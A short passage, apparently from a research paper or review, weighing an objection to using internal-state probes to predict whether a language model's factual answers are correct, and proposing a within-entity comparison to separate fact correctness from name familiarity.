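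The objection from Cheang and colleagues therefore applies more strongly to readings taken before the answer than to those that include a candidate answer. Tamoyan and colleagues come closest to answering it for the earlier readings, but their probes' overall AUROC mixes differences between entities with differences between facts about the same entity. A researcher could test the objection directly by comparing the probe's scores for a fact the model gets right and a fact it gets wrong about each of their 1,865 partly known entities, which would remove any advantage from familiarity with the name.
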